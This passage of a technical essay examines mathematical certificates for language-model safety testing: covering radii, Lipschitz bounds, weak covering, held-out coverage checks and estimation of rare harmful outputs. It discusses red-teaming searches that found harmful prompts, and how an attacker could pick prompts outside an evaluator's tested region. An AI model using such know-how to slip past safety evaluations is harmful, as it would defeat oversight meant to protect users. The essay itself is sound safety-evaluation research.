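The evaluator needs both a covering radius and a Lipschitz constant for the score to make a claim about what the target model does on untested prompts. With both, the claim takes one line to prove, but finding a Lipschitz constant that holds is much harder.

### The certificate

Let f(x) be the target model's score on prompt x, L the Lipschitz constant of f, and r the covering radius. Take any untested prompt x in the region, and let t be its nearest test. The two are at most r apart, so

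f(x) ≤ f(t) + L‖x − t‖ ≤ f(t) + Lr.

If every test scored at most s, then no prompt in the region scores above s + Lr.

The score f(x) is treated as a fixed number for each prompt, but a model's replies are partly random, so f(x) has to be the average score over the replies it might give. The certificate limits only this average, so a prompt with an average score of 0.3 could draw the worst possible reply 30% of the time.

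Turning the randomness off creates a different problem, because the score can then jump, and a function with jumps has no finite Lipschitz constant. In *BOReFT*, Agarwal, Angell and colleagues (2026) steer a language model by adjusting a vector inside it and score the output text. They note that without randomness the score is piecewise constant, so it stays the same while the vector changes a little, then jumps when the text changes. With random sampling, the average score in their setting changes continuously, although it may still change very steeply.

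The evaluator also measures f(t) imperfectly. If each measured score is at most e below the true average, the certificate becomes

f(x) ≤ s + e + Lr,

where s is now the highest measured score. Scoring several replies per prompt reduces e. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, the mean of m scores between 0 and 1 falls more than e below the true average with probability at most exp(−2me²). More replies don't correct a judge that consistently underrates harm, so the evaluator has to add the judge's largest likely underestimate to e.

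### A worked example with L = 6.75

Munshi and colleagues estimate L at 6.75 for Llama-3-8B. They don't explain how they got this figure, or say whether distances are measured in their two-axis square or in the space of the sentence encoder they also use. The example here assumes the square.

Suppose every test scored at most 0.3, and the evaluator wants to show that no prompt scores above 0.5. (In fact, the search on this model found prompts with an average score of 0.93.) Without measurement error, 6.75r can be at most 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, so r can be at most 0.0296. Covering the square at that radius takes at least 1/(πr²) = 363 tests, by the volume bound. A plain 24 × 24 grid does it with 576, so a certificate is practical in the square.

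In a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, the same radius takes at least 7.5 × 10¹⁴ tests. Using the same L in ten dimensions is an illustrative assumption. If the ten axes included the original two, the true L could not be higher, because extra coordinates never bring two prompts closer together. But L would have to be below 0.88 for a million tests to support the claim, because they leave a radius of at least 0.229. With L at 6.75, Lr is at least 1.54, which is more than the whole range of the score.

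The table shows how the numbers change with the test results and the measurement error, for L = 6.75 and a limit of 0.5.

| Highest tested score | Measurement error | Largest allowed radius | Minimum tests, unit square | Minimum tests, ten-dimensional cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0741 | 59 | 7.9 × 10¹⁰ |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.0296 | 363 | 7.5 × 10¹⁴ |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.0222 | 645 | 1.3 × 10¹⁶ |
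| 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.0148 | 1,451 | 7.7 × 10¹⁷ |

Even perfect scores on every test would not make the ten-dimensional certificate achievable. Measurement error also greatly increases the number of replies needed in the square. A 32 × 32 grid of 1,024 tests is fine enough for an error of 0.05, but being 95% sure that all 1,024 averages are that accurate takes 1,986 replies per prompt under Hoeffding's inequality, or about two million in total.

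If the distances behind the estimate are in the encoder's space instead, a radius of 0.0296 corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.9996 between unit vectors. Few pairs of prompts that differ in more than punctuation would be that close.

### Why no other plan can guarantee more

By Sukharev's theorem, a minimax design with n tests gives the best worst-case guarantee on the extreme value of a Lipschitz function that any strategy with n tests can achieve, including adaptive ones. Zhigljavsky and Noonan report that Žilinskas later extended the result to several functions at once, so it would also apply when an evaluator scores several kinds of harm separately.

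To see why, suppose a strategy ends up with a set of tests T, and every test returns the same score, c. The results fit a function that equals c everywhere, but they also fit c plus L times the distance to the nearest test, which has Lipschitz constant L and reaches c + L·r(T) at the worst-covered point. A minimax design has the smallest covering radius of any n tests, so no strategy can guarantee a smaller gap than it does between the highest tested score and the highest untested one.

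Sukharev's result assumes exact scores, tests that can be placed anywhere in the region and a single L that holds throughout it. Scores also differ between tests, so the evaluator can calculate a separate radius for each one. A test that scored f(t) rules out failures within (0.5 − f(t))/L of it. With L = 6.75, a test that scored 0.1 covers a radius of 0.059, while one that scored 0.4 covers only 0.015. So it makes sense to add tests around the prompts that came closest to failing, even though no fixed rule for doing this improves the worst case.

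Fewer tests are enough when the score is smoother. Pronzato gives an error bound for scores whose gradient (the direction and rate of steepest change) is Lipschitz. If the evaluator knows the gradient at each test and uses it to extrapolate the score linearly, the error is at most a constant times r² instead of r. If that constant were also 6.75, an error of 0.2 in ten dimensions would allow a radius of 0.172, and the minimum number of tests would fall from 7.5 × 10¹⁴ to about 17 million. But to measure a gradient, the evaluator would have to move each prompt slightly in every direction, and there may be no prompts at those nearby points.

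### Random surfaces

Johnson, Moore and Ylvisaker studied typical functions instead of the worst one. They treated the unknown function as a random surface whose values at two points are more strongly correlated the closer the points are. A method called kriging predicts such a surface at untested points with a weighted combination of the tested values, and also gives the variance of each prediction.

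"Minimax and maximin distance designs" (Johnson, Moore and Ylvisaker, 1990) proves that as the correlations between values at different points become weak, minimax designs minimise the largest prediction variance anywhere in the region. Among designs with the same covering radius, the best is one whose worst-covered points each have as many equally near tests as possible. In the same limit, maximin designs make the tested values as close to independent as possible.

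In this limit, the share of the variance that the tests remove at a point is roughly the sum of the point's squared correlations with the tests. The nearest tests dominate this sum, so the hardest point to predict is the one farthest from its nearest test. Weak correlations also mean that even the best design, which the theorem identifies, leaves almost all of the variance in place. If the score at a prompt has a correlation of 0.1 with the score at its nearest test, that test removes only 1% of the variance.

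For stronger correlations, Pronzato cites Schaback's result that, for many correlation functions, an increasing function of the covering radius still bounds the largest prediction error. The prediction variance depends on where the tests are, not on their scores, so adapting to the results doesn't help here either. But the evaluator needs to know the correlation function, which for harm scores is no easier to find than L.

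### Bounds on the average score

Machine-learning researchers often justify covering-radius selection with a theorem by Sener and Savarese (2017), in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*. They wanted to choose which images in a pool people should label, so that a classifier trained on those images would do well on the rest. The theorem compares the classifier's average loss, a measure of its error, on the whole pool and on the labelled images. With C classes, a maximum loss of B and a pool of N images, the gap between the two averages is at most

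r(λ₁ + λ₂BC) + √(B² ln(1/γ) / (2N))

with probability at least 1 − γ. Here λ₁ is the Lipschitz constant of the loss for a fixed label, and λ₂ is that of the probability that an image has a given label. The theorem also assumes that the pool is an independent random sample and that the trained classifier has zero loss on every labelled image.

An evaluator can't use this bound as a safety certificate, because it limits only the average score. If the average over 10,000 prompts is 0.01, a hundred of them could still have the maximum score of 1. The evaluator also doesn't train the target model on the tests, and has no reason to expect a score of exactly zero on all of them.

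Equilbey (2026), in *Does coverage explain core-set active learning?*, found that the proof requires zero loss on each labelled image for every label the image could have had, not just the one observed. Suppose each image's label is decided by a coin flip, and a classifier trained on one labelled image gives that label to every image. It has zero loss on the labelled image and both Lipschitz constants are zero, so the stated bound is close to zero for a large pool, but the classifier is wrong on about half the pool.

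Equilbey also shows how small the radius r must be for the bound to be informative. Let Δ be the smallest distance between two images in the pool with different labels, and suppose the labels are certain. The probability of one of those labels then goes from 0 to 1 over a distance of Δ, so λ₂ is at least 1/Δ. The bound is therefore below the maximum loss only if r is less than Δ/C. A better proof removes the factor C, but r must still be less than Δ. At such a radius, every image in the pool already has the same label as its nearest labelled image.

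On a pool of 2,000 handwritten digits, farthest-first selection had to label between 88% and 93% of the images to get its radius below Δ, depending on which of eight distances Equilbey used. Four of the distances came from networks trained to recognise digits, and even the best of these networks, which classified 95% of test images correctly, required labelling 88%. A better representation separated most of the digits but left a few pairs with different labels close together, and the closest such pair determines Δ.

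For estimating an average score, the average distance from each prompt in the pool to its nearest test is more useful than the covering radius. If each test's score is weighted by the number of prompts nearest to it, the weighted average differs from the average over the pool by at most L times that average distance. This follows from applying the Lipschitz condition to each prompt separately. In the square with four tests, the average distance is 0.19, compared with a covering radius of 0.354. In Equilbey's image experiments, choosing points to reduce the average distance also gave more accurate classifiers than random selection. The covering radius did not consistently predict the gap that the theorem is about. These experiments used small pools, at most 148 labels and mostly linear classifiers.

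### Estimating L from tests

For any two tested prompts x and z, the evaluator can compute the slope |f(x) − f(z)| / ‖x − z‖. Since L is the largest slope over all pairs in the region, every accurately measured slope is a lower bound on L. *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) argues that, for functions in general, data can support a lower confidence bound on L but not an upper one unless every possible input has been sampled. The lower bound approaches the true constant as the data grow, so the paper suggests using it as an estimate.

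How quickly the estimate of L approaches the true value depends on the dimension. Suppose the score is zero except on one cone-shaped spike of radius 0.148, which rises to 1 with a slope of 6.75. In the unit square, the spike covers 6.9% of the area, so at least one of a few dozen random tests will probably land on it. In the ten-dimensional unit cube, a random test lands on it about once in 77 million attempts, and until one does, every measured slope is zero. *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (2017) also shows that estimating L becomes harder as the dimension grows, whatever the function.

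One can estimate L by extrapolating beyond the largest observed slope. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) describes a method by Wood and colleagues. The user samples many batches of pairs and records the largest slope in each. The user then fits a reverse Weibull distribution, which has a finite upper end, to these maxima and takes that upper end as the estimate of L. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) describes a related method, CLEVER, which samples the size of a neural network's gradient near one input. CLEVER gives a local constant and requires access to the gradients, which users of a commercial model don't normally have.

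Extrapolation works if the steepest places resemble the ones already sampled, but it can't detect a sharp change that no sampled pair straddles. *Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch* (2026) built a control problem in which the error was flat at every sampled point and grew beyond a certain speed. The constant estimated from the sampled slopes produced a false certificate, and a correct certificate needed a bound 31.7 times as large. If 6.75 were too low by that factor, the worked example in the square would need about 365,000 tests instead of 363.

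Measurement error can also make L look too large. If two scores are each off by 0.05 in opposite directions and the prompts are 0.01 apart, the error alone adds 10 to the slope. Pairs of close prompts are the most informative about L, but they also need the most replies because dividing by a small distance magnifies the error.

### Neighbouring prompts with different behaviour

A few words can change whether a request is harmful. "Write a message that threatens my neighbour" and "Write a message that does not threaten my neighbour" share a topic and nearly all their words. Suppose an encoder gives them a cosine similarity of 0.995, which is a distance of 0.1, and the target model scores 0.9 on one and 0 on the other. Then L is at least 9. If the similarity were 0.99995, the distance would be 0.01 and L would be at least 90. Changing a number can also make a request harmful, as when a question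 about a medicine switches from a normal dose to a fatal one.

If the highest tested score is 0.2 below the limit, any two prompts whose scores differ by 0.9 restrict the radius to 0.2/0.9, or 22%, of the distance between them. For the certificate to hold, the tests must therefore be packed more closely than the closest such pair, much as the core-set bound requires a radius below Δ. The evaluator would have to cover the whole region at that density, since nobody knows in advance where the other pairs are.

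A critic can check any published certificate with little effort by taking prompts from the region, changing one word or number in each, and measuring the resulting slopes. A single accurately measured slope above the stated L refutes the assumption, and the critic doesn't need to know how the evaluator chose the tests. Passing the check is weaker evidence, because prompts that weren't sampled may have steeper slopes.

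In the maps by Munshi and colleagues, the harm score shifted sharply at particular levels of claimed authority on all three main target models. For Llama-3-8B, the score stayed high except in narrow bands near 0.35, 0.55 and 0.80 on the authority axis, where it dropped. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, safe and unsafe cells were mixed together, and small changes in a prompt's coordinates could switch the model between safe and unsafe behaviour.

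The maps can't show how steep these changes are. The centres of neighbouring cells are 0.04 apart, so a change from 0 to 1 between them appears as a slope of 25 even if it is a sudden jump. Each cell also keeps only the most harmful prompt found there, so two neighbouring cells can both look uniformly bad even though most prompts in them are harmless. This matters for the certificate because a safety claim concerns the worst prompt near each point, and a single test scores only one prompt.

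Other theoretical work on language models assumes the smoothness that a certificate needs. One result by Agarwal and colleagues requires the score to be Lipschitz in an encoder's distance. This holds by construction for a word-guessing game, with L = 1, because the score is itself a cosine similarity between embeddings. They state that it is an assumption for their molecule-design tasks. Thompson (2025), in *How Much Data Is Enough?*, derives guarantees for models that combine images and text if their outputs vary smoothly with the prompt's embedding. Thompson supports this condition by noting that most of the variance in text embeddings lies in a few directions. That leaves fewer dimensions to cover, but a model's behaviour can still change abruptly along any of those directions.

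### Failures that fill an area

The maps also support a more optimistic view. Munshi and colleagues argue that failures form "behavioral attraction basins", extended regions where many different prompts lead to similar unsafe behaviour. On Llama-3-8B, 370 of the 394 cells the search filled scored above 0.5, and most of these joined into one large area. On GPT-OSS-20B, 64% of the filled cells scored above 0.5, and they were more fragmented. GPT-5-Mini had no cells above 0.5.

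They then tested whether the basins survive when something alters each prompt before it reaches Llama-3-8B. Of the failing cells, 76.5% still failed with a filter for unusual text, 70.0% with a program that paraphrases the prompt, and 27.3% with a rewriter that follows a set of safety principles. The other cells either dropped to a score of 0.5 or less, or no longer contained a prompt. The paraphrasing result suggests that many of these failures don't depend on exact wording.

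If most failures are this wide, even a coarse set of well-spread tests should find them. That is a good reason to spread the tests out, but it doesn't supply the missing constant. A certificate must also rule out narrow failures, and finding wide ones provides little evidence about those. Narrow failures may also become a larger share of those that remain as testers find the wide ones and the developer fixes them.

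Munshi and colleagues estimate that the paraphrasing defence can move two prompts up to about 23 times farther apart. If a developer puts it in front of a model with L = 6.75, the combined system's Lipschitz constant could be as high as 6.75 × 23, or about 155. A certificate for the bare model therefore doesn't apply to the product that people use, even if the defence makes the average reply safer.

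### Smooth errors, jumps and where an attacker looks

The spike in the ten-dimensional cube was hard to find, but its slope at least forced it to have some width. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule*, works out this relationship for simulated control tasks in which a language model writes a program that simulates a physical system and a planner uses it to choose actions. A check accepts the program if it reproduces a sample of the real system's behaviour. The paper examines which kinds of error can pass this check.

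Suppose the program and the real system both have Lipschitz constants of at most L, and they differ by η at some point. Their difference changes by at most 2L per unit of distance, so they differ by more than a tolerance ε everywhere within (η − ε)/(2L) of that point. In k dimensions, away from the boundary, the error therefore fills a volume of at least ((η − ε)/L)ᵏ when distance means the largest difference in any coordinate. An error of the same size can fill a smaller volume only if L is larger. A discontinuous error has no minimum volume. For example, if the program omits a wall that stops a cart instantly, the affected region can be arbitrarily small.

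The same reasoning applies to a harm score. If a score with L = 6.75 reaches 1 at some prompt, it is above 0.5 within a distance of 0.074 of that prompt. Away from the edges, the region within that distance covers about 1.7% of the unit square but only about one part in 79 billion of the ten-dimensional unit cube. Smoothness therefore makes failures easy to hit by chance in two dimensions but barely helps in ten.

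In one experiment, the real system was a cart on a track with a wall, and the simulator was correct except that it left out the wall. The simulator predicted a large reward on the far side, so the planner drove the cart into the wall in every episode and kept it there. With the wall at position 8, the planner earned 0.02, compared with 17.77 when the simulator included the wall. The check used 40 random runs of 80 steps and often missed the error because random runs rarely reached the wall.

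Aguilar Martín then calculated what the check does guarantee near the starting position. Every point in that region is within 0.363 of a sampled step, except with a small probability that the random runs left a gap. So if the program and the real system both have Lipschitz constants of at most 5.77, they differ by less than 4.2, the size of the wall error, throughout the region. The 5.77 limit is about 4.5 times the Lipschitz constant of the cart's motion without the wall, so the certificate rules out a broad class of smooth errors. It doesn't rule out the wall error, because the wall causes a jump and lies outside the certified region.

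Only 1.9% of the 1.3 million situations in which the planner consulted the program were also in the certified region. The planner was searching for high rewards, and the program predicted the largest reward beyond the wall. An attacker searching for harmful replies has a similar incentive to leave the region the evaluator covered, although nobody has measured the equivalent share for prompts.

The damage from the error depended on the search method. A second planner, which explored less of the space beyond the wall, lost essentially nothing with the same faulty program. An untested region may therefore be harmless against one attacker and disastrous against another, even though the covering radius measured over the tested region is the same in both cases.

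## Covering most prompts instead of all of them

A few badly covered points can determine the covering radius of an entire region, and in high dimension the evaluator can neither find them all nor run enough tests to cover them. Weak covering requires only that a stated share of the region, such as 99%, has a test nearby. The rest may be far from any test.

Let F(r) be the share of the region within distance r of a test, which is also the probability that a point picked at random from the region is that close to a test. The 99% covering radius is the smallest r for which F(r) reaches 0.99, and the ordinary covering radius is the smallest r for which it reaches 1. With four tests in the unit square, leaving out 1% of the area reduces the radius only from 0.354 to 0.329, but the reduction can be much larger in higher dimensions.

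Weak covering is also much easier to measure, because about 1% of random check points land in the worst-covered 1% of the region, while almost none land on the single worst-covered point. Noonan and Zhigljavsky (2022) note in *Improving exploration strategies in large dimensions and rate of convergence* that simple random sampling gives very accurate estimates of the covered share even in very high dimension.

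### Why corners are so expensive

In Zhigljavsky and Noonan's 512-test design, a radius of 1.35 covers 99.9% of the ten-dimensional cube, but covering all of it needs a radius of 2.12. *Efficient quantization and weak covering of high dimensional cubes* (Noonan and Zhigljavsky, 2020) studies the same kind of design in other dimensions. The table shows its results, converted to radii in a cube with sides from −1 to 1.

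| Dimension | Tests | Radius for 99% | Radius for 100% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16 | 1.22 | 1.80 | 0.68 |
| 7 | 64 | 1.18 | 1.94 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 512 | 1.24 | 2.12 | 0.58 |
| 15 | 16,384 | 1.41 | 2.40 | 0.59 |
| 20 | 524,288 | 1.58 | 2.65 | 0.60 |

The ratio provably tends to 1/√3, or about 0.577, as the dimension grows. This limit is the same for any coverage below 100%, so in very high dimension 50% and 99.99% coverage need almost the same radius.

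The factor 1/√3 comes from comparing a typical point's distance to the nearest test with that of the worst corners of the cube. Every coordinate of every test is 1/2 or −1/2. A random point's coordinate differs from the closer of these values by an amount uniformly distributed between 0 and 1/2, whose square averages 1/12. Over d coordinates, the squared distance to the nearest test is therefore close to d/12 for almost every point. The design uses only half of the sign combinations, but this adds very little to the distance. At a corner, every coordinate differs by at least 1/2, and the worst corners have a squared distance of (d + 8)/4. As d grows, the ratio of the squared distances tends to 1/3, so the ratio of the distances tends to 1/√3.

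Corners are therefore unusually far from the tests, and a cube has 1,024 of them in ten dimensions and about a million in twenty. Putting tests on corners is wasteful because, in ten dimensions, only 1/1,024 of a small ball centred on a corner lies inside the cube. Noonan and Zhigljavsky advise against trying to cover the corners.

The choice between full and weak covering can change which design looks better. In *Non-lattice covering and quantization of high dimensional sets* (2020), Noonan and Zhigljavsky compare the 512 tests with a design that uses all 1,024 sign combinations. Doubling the tests reduces the full covering radius from 2.12 to 1.58, but reduces the 99.9% radius only from 1.35 to 1.27. Adjusted for the number of tests, the larger design is clearly better for full coverage, while the smaller one is slightly better for 99.9% coverage.

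Weak covering reduces the required radius much less in a region without corners. With a million random tests on a sphere in 768 dimensions, a typical point is about 1.29 from its nearest test, and no design of that size can cover the whole sphere at a radius below 1.28. The volume bound also limits weak covering. In 768 dimensions, covering only half the region lowers the smallest radius the bound allows by less than 0.1%.

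Outliers in a pool of real prompts can inflate the radius, as corners do. In the earlier example of 10,000 scraped prompts, an evaluator who accepts 98% coverage could leave all 200 gibberish strings uncovered.

### Pulling the tests towards the centre

Tests spread evenly over a high-dimensional cube cover it poorly. Zhigljavsky and Noonan show that in the cube [−1, 1]^d, the mean squared distance from a random point to a test at z is ‖z‖² + d/3. In 50 dimensions, this is 16.7 for a test at the centre and averages 33.3 for a test placed at random. Tests near the centre are closer to most of the cube, but if they are too close together they cover the same points.

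The best compromise in their experiments was to draw the tests from a smaller cube in the middle. With 1,024 random tests in 50 dimensions, this reduced the 90% covering radius from 4.52 to 3.97. In ten dimensions, it reduced the radius by less than 2%. By the same formulas, a single test at the centre of the 50-dimensional cube covers 90% of it at a radius of about 4.40, which is smaller than the 4.52 needed with 1,024 random tests spread over the whole cube.

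That comparison also shows that a radius this large guarantees little. A typical point of the cube is 4.1 from the centre, so a test can "cover" that point at a radius of 4.40 without resembling it at all. The advice also suits safety testing poorly, because the prompts near the centre of a pool are the most typical.

### Where the usual formula fails

A standard formula gives the share of a cube of volume 1 that n random tests cover at radius r:

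F(r) ≈ 1 − exp(−n V_d rᵈ),

where V_d is the volume of a ball of radius 1. It is correct in the limit of very many tests. For 10,000 tests in 20 dimensions and a radius of 0.8, it gives 95%. The true share, according to Noonan and Zhigljavsky, is about 13%.

The formula assumes that each test's ball lies entirely inside the cube. But the cube's sides have length 1, so no ball of radius 0.8 fits inside it, and most of each ball's volume lies outside it. The formula therefore also greatly underestimates the number of tests needed. For 90% coverage of the cube at radius 0.9, it gives 734 random tests, but the true number is about 54,000.

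More tests would eventually make the balls small enough for most to fit inside the cube, but the number needed is unrealistic. At a radius of 0.1, the formula gives about 9 × 10²¹ tests to cover 90% of the cube. Even at that radius, nearly every ball sticks out, because 99% of random points in 20 dimensions are within 0.1 of a face.

### Checking coverage with held-out prompts

So far, "99%" has meant 99% of a region's volume, which matters little if most of that volume contains no prompts. The evaluator can instead cover 99% of a distribution of prompts, such as the traffic a chatbot receives. To check this coverage, the evaluator needs a held-out sample of prompts, drawn independently from the distribution and not used to choose the tests.

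If a share q of the distribution is farther than r from every test, the chance that N held-out prompts all miss that share is (1 − q)ᴺ. With q = 0.1% and N = 3,000, this chance is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. So if all 3,000 held-out prompts are within r of a test, the evaluator can say with about 95% confidence that at least 99.9% of the distribution is too.

The dimension does not appear in this calculation and affects only how large r has to be for the held-out prompts to pass. The evaluator can also set r to the largest held-out distance instead of choosing it in advance. The claim of 99.9% coverage is then false only if all 3,000 held-out distances are below the true 99.9% radius, which again has a probability of about 5%.

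If some held-out prompts are farther away than r, the evaluator can still state a weaker bound. With three such prompts out of 3,000, the 95% upper limit on the uncovered share is about 0.26%.

The check takes little compute because it runs only the encoder, not the target model. Embedding three million held-out prompts could support a claim about all but one in a million prompts. But the check measures only distances, so a claim about behaviour still needs evidence of smoothness.

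### Running the model on random prompts

The same arithmetic applies to failures. If the evaluator gives the target model N independent prompts and sees no failure, the failure rate is below about 3/N with 95% confidence. The 3 is −ln(0.05), or 2.996, rounded. Kaur's figure of 0.57% for 520 prompts with no failures follows this rule.

This bound doesn't depend on an encoder, a distance or a smoothness assumption. An evaluator who can run the held-out prompts through the target model therefore learns more about the model's failure rate than one who only measures the prompts' distances. A covering design is better suited to finding kinds of failure that random prompts would rarely trigger.

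A failure with probability p goes undetected in N tests with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. With 3,000 tests, a failure that affects one prompt in a thousand goes undetected 5% of the time, and one that affects one in ten thousand goes undetected 74% of the time. Showing 99.999% reliability takes about 300,000 tests without a failure, and Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, call tight bounds at such low failure rates prohibitive to obtain.

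Here p is the chance that a random prompt draws a failure in a single reply, so it can understate how many prompts are capable of drawing one over many replies. Angell, Singhal and colleagues gave five models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak (*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, 2026). With the randomness turned off, Llama-3.1-8B replied harmfully to 1.6% of them. After 10,000 random replies to each request, it had given at least one harmful reply to 74%.

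### What breaks these bounds

Both bounds assume that the evaluator did not use the held-out prompts to choose the tests. Suppose the evaluator finds the held-out prompt farthest from its nearest test, adds it to the test set, and repeats until every held-out prompt is within r of a test. The sample then passes by construction, so the result is not evidence that the tests cover other prompts. Adding those tests may be a good idea, but checking the new design requires a fresh sample.

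Testing many designs on one sample causes a milder version of the same problem. An evaluator who compares 20 designs and reports one that passed needs about 6,000 held-out prompts, instead of 3,000, to keep the overall confidence at 95%.

Dependence between prompts can do more damage. If a generator wrote the 3,000 prompts by lightly rewording 100 templates, the sample may be little more informative than 100 independent prompts, and the bound then rises from 0.1% to about 3%. Prompts from the same user or conversation cause a similar problem.

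The distribution can also change after the evaluation. If no kind of prompt becomes more than ten times as common as before, a share of 0.1% can grow to at most 1%. There is no such limit if users start sending prompts that the old distribution did not contain, for instance after the developer launches the product in a new country.

### Attackers and large deployments

An attacker is an extreme case of a changed distribution. Even if the tests cover 99.9% of ordinary prompts, an attacker can choose every prompt from the remaining 0.1%, so that none of the attacker's prompts are covered. Publishing the test set makes these prompts easier to find, because anyone with the same encoder can search for prompts far from every test. A successful prompt also stops being rare once it circulates online.

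Even without attackers, an uncovered share of 0.1% amounts to a million prompts if a model receives a billion. The tests provide no information about these prompts, though not all of them are failures. Lowering the upper limit on the uncovered share to one in a billion would take about three billion held-out prompts.

Rare failures have the same problem. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a model that is likely to comply with a harmful request on one prompt in a hundred million. By the miss formula, a test of a million prompts has a 99% chance of containing no such prompt. A deployment of ten billion prompts would contain about a hundred of them.

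### Choosing tests that cover the most probability

An evaluator who has given up on covering everything has less reason to minimise the covering radius. *Active Learning Through a Covering Lens* (2022) introduces ProbCover, which instead fixes the radius and chooses the examples that cover the largest share of the distribution. Yehuda, Dekel and colleagues developed it to choose which images people should label when the budget allows only a few labels.

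Their argument starts from a bound on the error of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each image the label of the closest labelled one. Call the ball of radius δ around an image pure if every image in it has the same label. Then

error rate ≤ share not covered at radius δ + share whose balls are not pure.

This is because any image that the classifier gets wrong is either farther than δ from every labelled image or within δ of one with a different label, in which case its ball is not pure.

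Increasing δ covers more images but leaves fewer balls pure. With many labels, a small δ is enough to cover everything, so minimising the covering radius makes sense. With few labels, full coverage requires such a large δ that hardly any ball is pure, and the bound is useless. Yehuda and colleagues therefore pick a δ at which most balls are pure and cover as much as they can.

ProbCover repeatedly adds the image that has the most uncovered images within δ. The covered share is submodular, so this greedy procedure achieves at least 63% of the best possible coverage. In an illustration with 600 points and five selections, covering-radius selection chose only outliers, while ProbCover chose points from dense areas. ProbCover also gave significantly more accurate classifiers on several image benchmarks when labels were very scarce.

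The bound applies to safety testing if the labels are "safe" and "unsafe". If the model passes every test, the nearest-neighbour rule labels every prompt safe, so the rule's error rate equals the model's failure rate. If the tests also cover 97% of prompts at radius δ and 95% of prompts have pure balls, at most 8% of prompts fail. This bound uses an average in place of the Lipschitz constant, so a few abrupt changes in behaviour no longer make it useless.

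Estimating the purity is harder for prompts than for images. Yehuda and colleagues group the images into clusters, treat the clusters as labels, and take the largest δ at which at least 95% of balls are pure. This is reasonable for objects in photographs. But prompts in a cluster will usually share a topic, and a model can handle one request safely and another on the same topic unsafely. Even if the estimate were right, the 5% of impure balls would keep the bound far above the rates that matter in a large deployment.

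The choice of δ also affects which examples ProbCover selects. *Generalized Coverage for More Robust Low-Budget Active Learning* (Bae, Noh and Sutherland, 2024) found that smoother notions of coverage, without a sharp cutoff at δ, are much less sensitive to such settings. Its method also beat existing ones on several image benchmarks with few labels. Both methods favour common prompts over rare ones, as k-means and facility location do, which is a drawback for red-teaming.

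### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Testing N prompts without a failure shows only that the failure rate is probably below 3/N. Several recent methods try to estimate rates below that limit. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that such methods are useful because there may be too many possible inputs to search thoroughly, so a method that has to find a failing input can't rule out catastrophic behaviour.

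One approach, used by Angell and colleagues, is to estimate how likely a harmful reply is on each prompt, even when none appears, through importance sampling. They alter the target model's internal activations to make harmful replies more common, sample from this unsafe version, and weight each reply by how likely the original model is to produce it relative to the unsafe version. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and 500 replies were enough to measure probabilities of around one in ten thousand.

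They also found that harmless rewordings of a request could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. A Lipschitz constant can barely reflect this. If a rewording raises the probability from 0.00001 to 0.01, the model fails a thousand times as often, but the average score moves by only about 0.01.

An unsafe version of a model can mislead if it fails in a different way from the original. The LessWrong post *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* also uses a second model to extrapolate the rate of harmful behaviour. A commenter described a case in which the second model tends to use the insult "numbskull". Mixing that model with the original makes "numbskull" more common but doesn't change how often "buffoon" appears, so the extrapolated rate for insults in general is wrong. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language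 Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model and regularly shift effort towards partial replies that look likely to end in a failure.

Estimators can also be consistently too high or too low. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) tested several on small transformers, for outputs that occur on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs. Methods that searched for triggering inputs often found none and returned an estimate of zero. A method that recombined parts of the model's activations tended to overestimate. For a safety audit, an overestimate may be preferable to an underestimate.

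### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the probability p that each tested prompt draws the harmful behaviour to forecast the highest p in a much larger deployment. They found that among the riskiest prompts, −ln p tends to fall by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. They fit this trend to the ten highest values of p in the test and extend it to the size of the deployment.

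For example, suppose the worst prompt in 100 typically has p = 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has p = 10⁻⁴, so the exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in prompts, it will be about −2.7 for the worst in 10,000 and about −1.8 for the worst in 100,000, a probability of 1.7%. In a test of 1,000 prompts with one reply each, the behavior would almost certainly not have appeared.

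Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. In most experiments they measured the probability of one specific harmful output, which takes much less compute than sampling replies. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst case among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sizes they tried, forecasts were that close 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time.

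The deployments in these experiments came from the same source as the tests and were at most a thousand times larger. The study did not cover distribution changes or attackers who adapt to the model. Angell and colleagues later combined the approach with their own estimates and reported accurate predictions of average and worst-case harm on unseen requests.

Schwarzer and Niekum found a less favourable case. Using real user prompts marked as toxic in a public dataset, they measured the probability that a model's reply began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one of the worse examples, a forecast from 250 prompts for another 2,050 was too low by a factor of about 60.

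They trace such errors to two assumptions, that the trend continues beyond the tested prompts and that the test includes the kinds of prompt that turn out worst in deployment. A kind that makes up one prompt in 10,000 will probably be missing from a test of 1,000 prompts but present in a deployment of a million, in which case the fitted trend describes only the other prompts.

Spreading the tests out in embedding space might help fill this gap in coverage. But the tests would then no longer be a random sample, so the evaluator would need to correct the forecast for how they were chosen.

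Schwarzer and Niekum argue that if a model's behaviour on common prompts carries little information about its behaviour on rare ones, no forecast from common prompts can succeed. They propose instead to fine-tune the model until the forecast becomes accurate. This reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in a password-guarding game and about 14 in a simulated grid with rare traps.

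## What experiments with spread-out prompts have found

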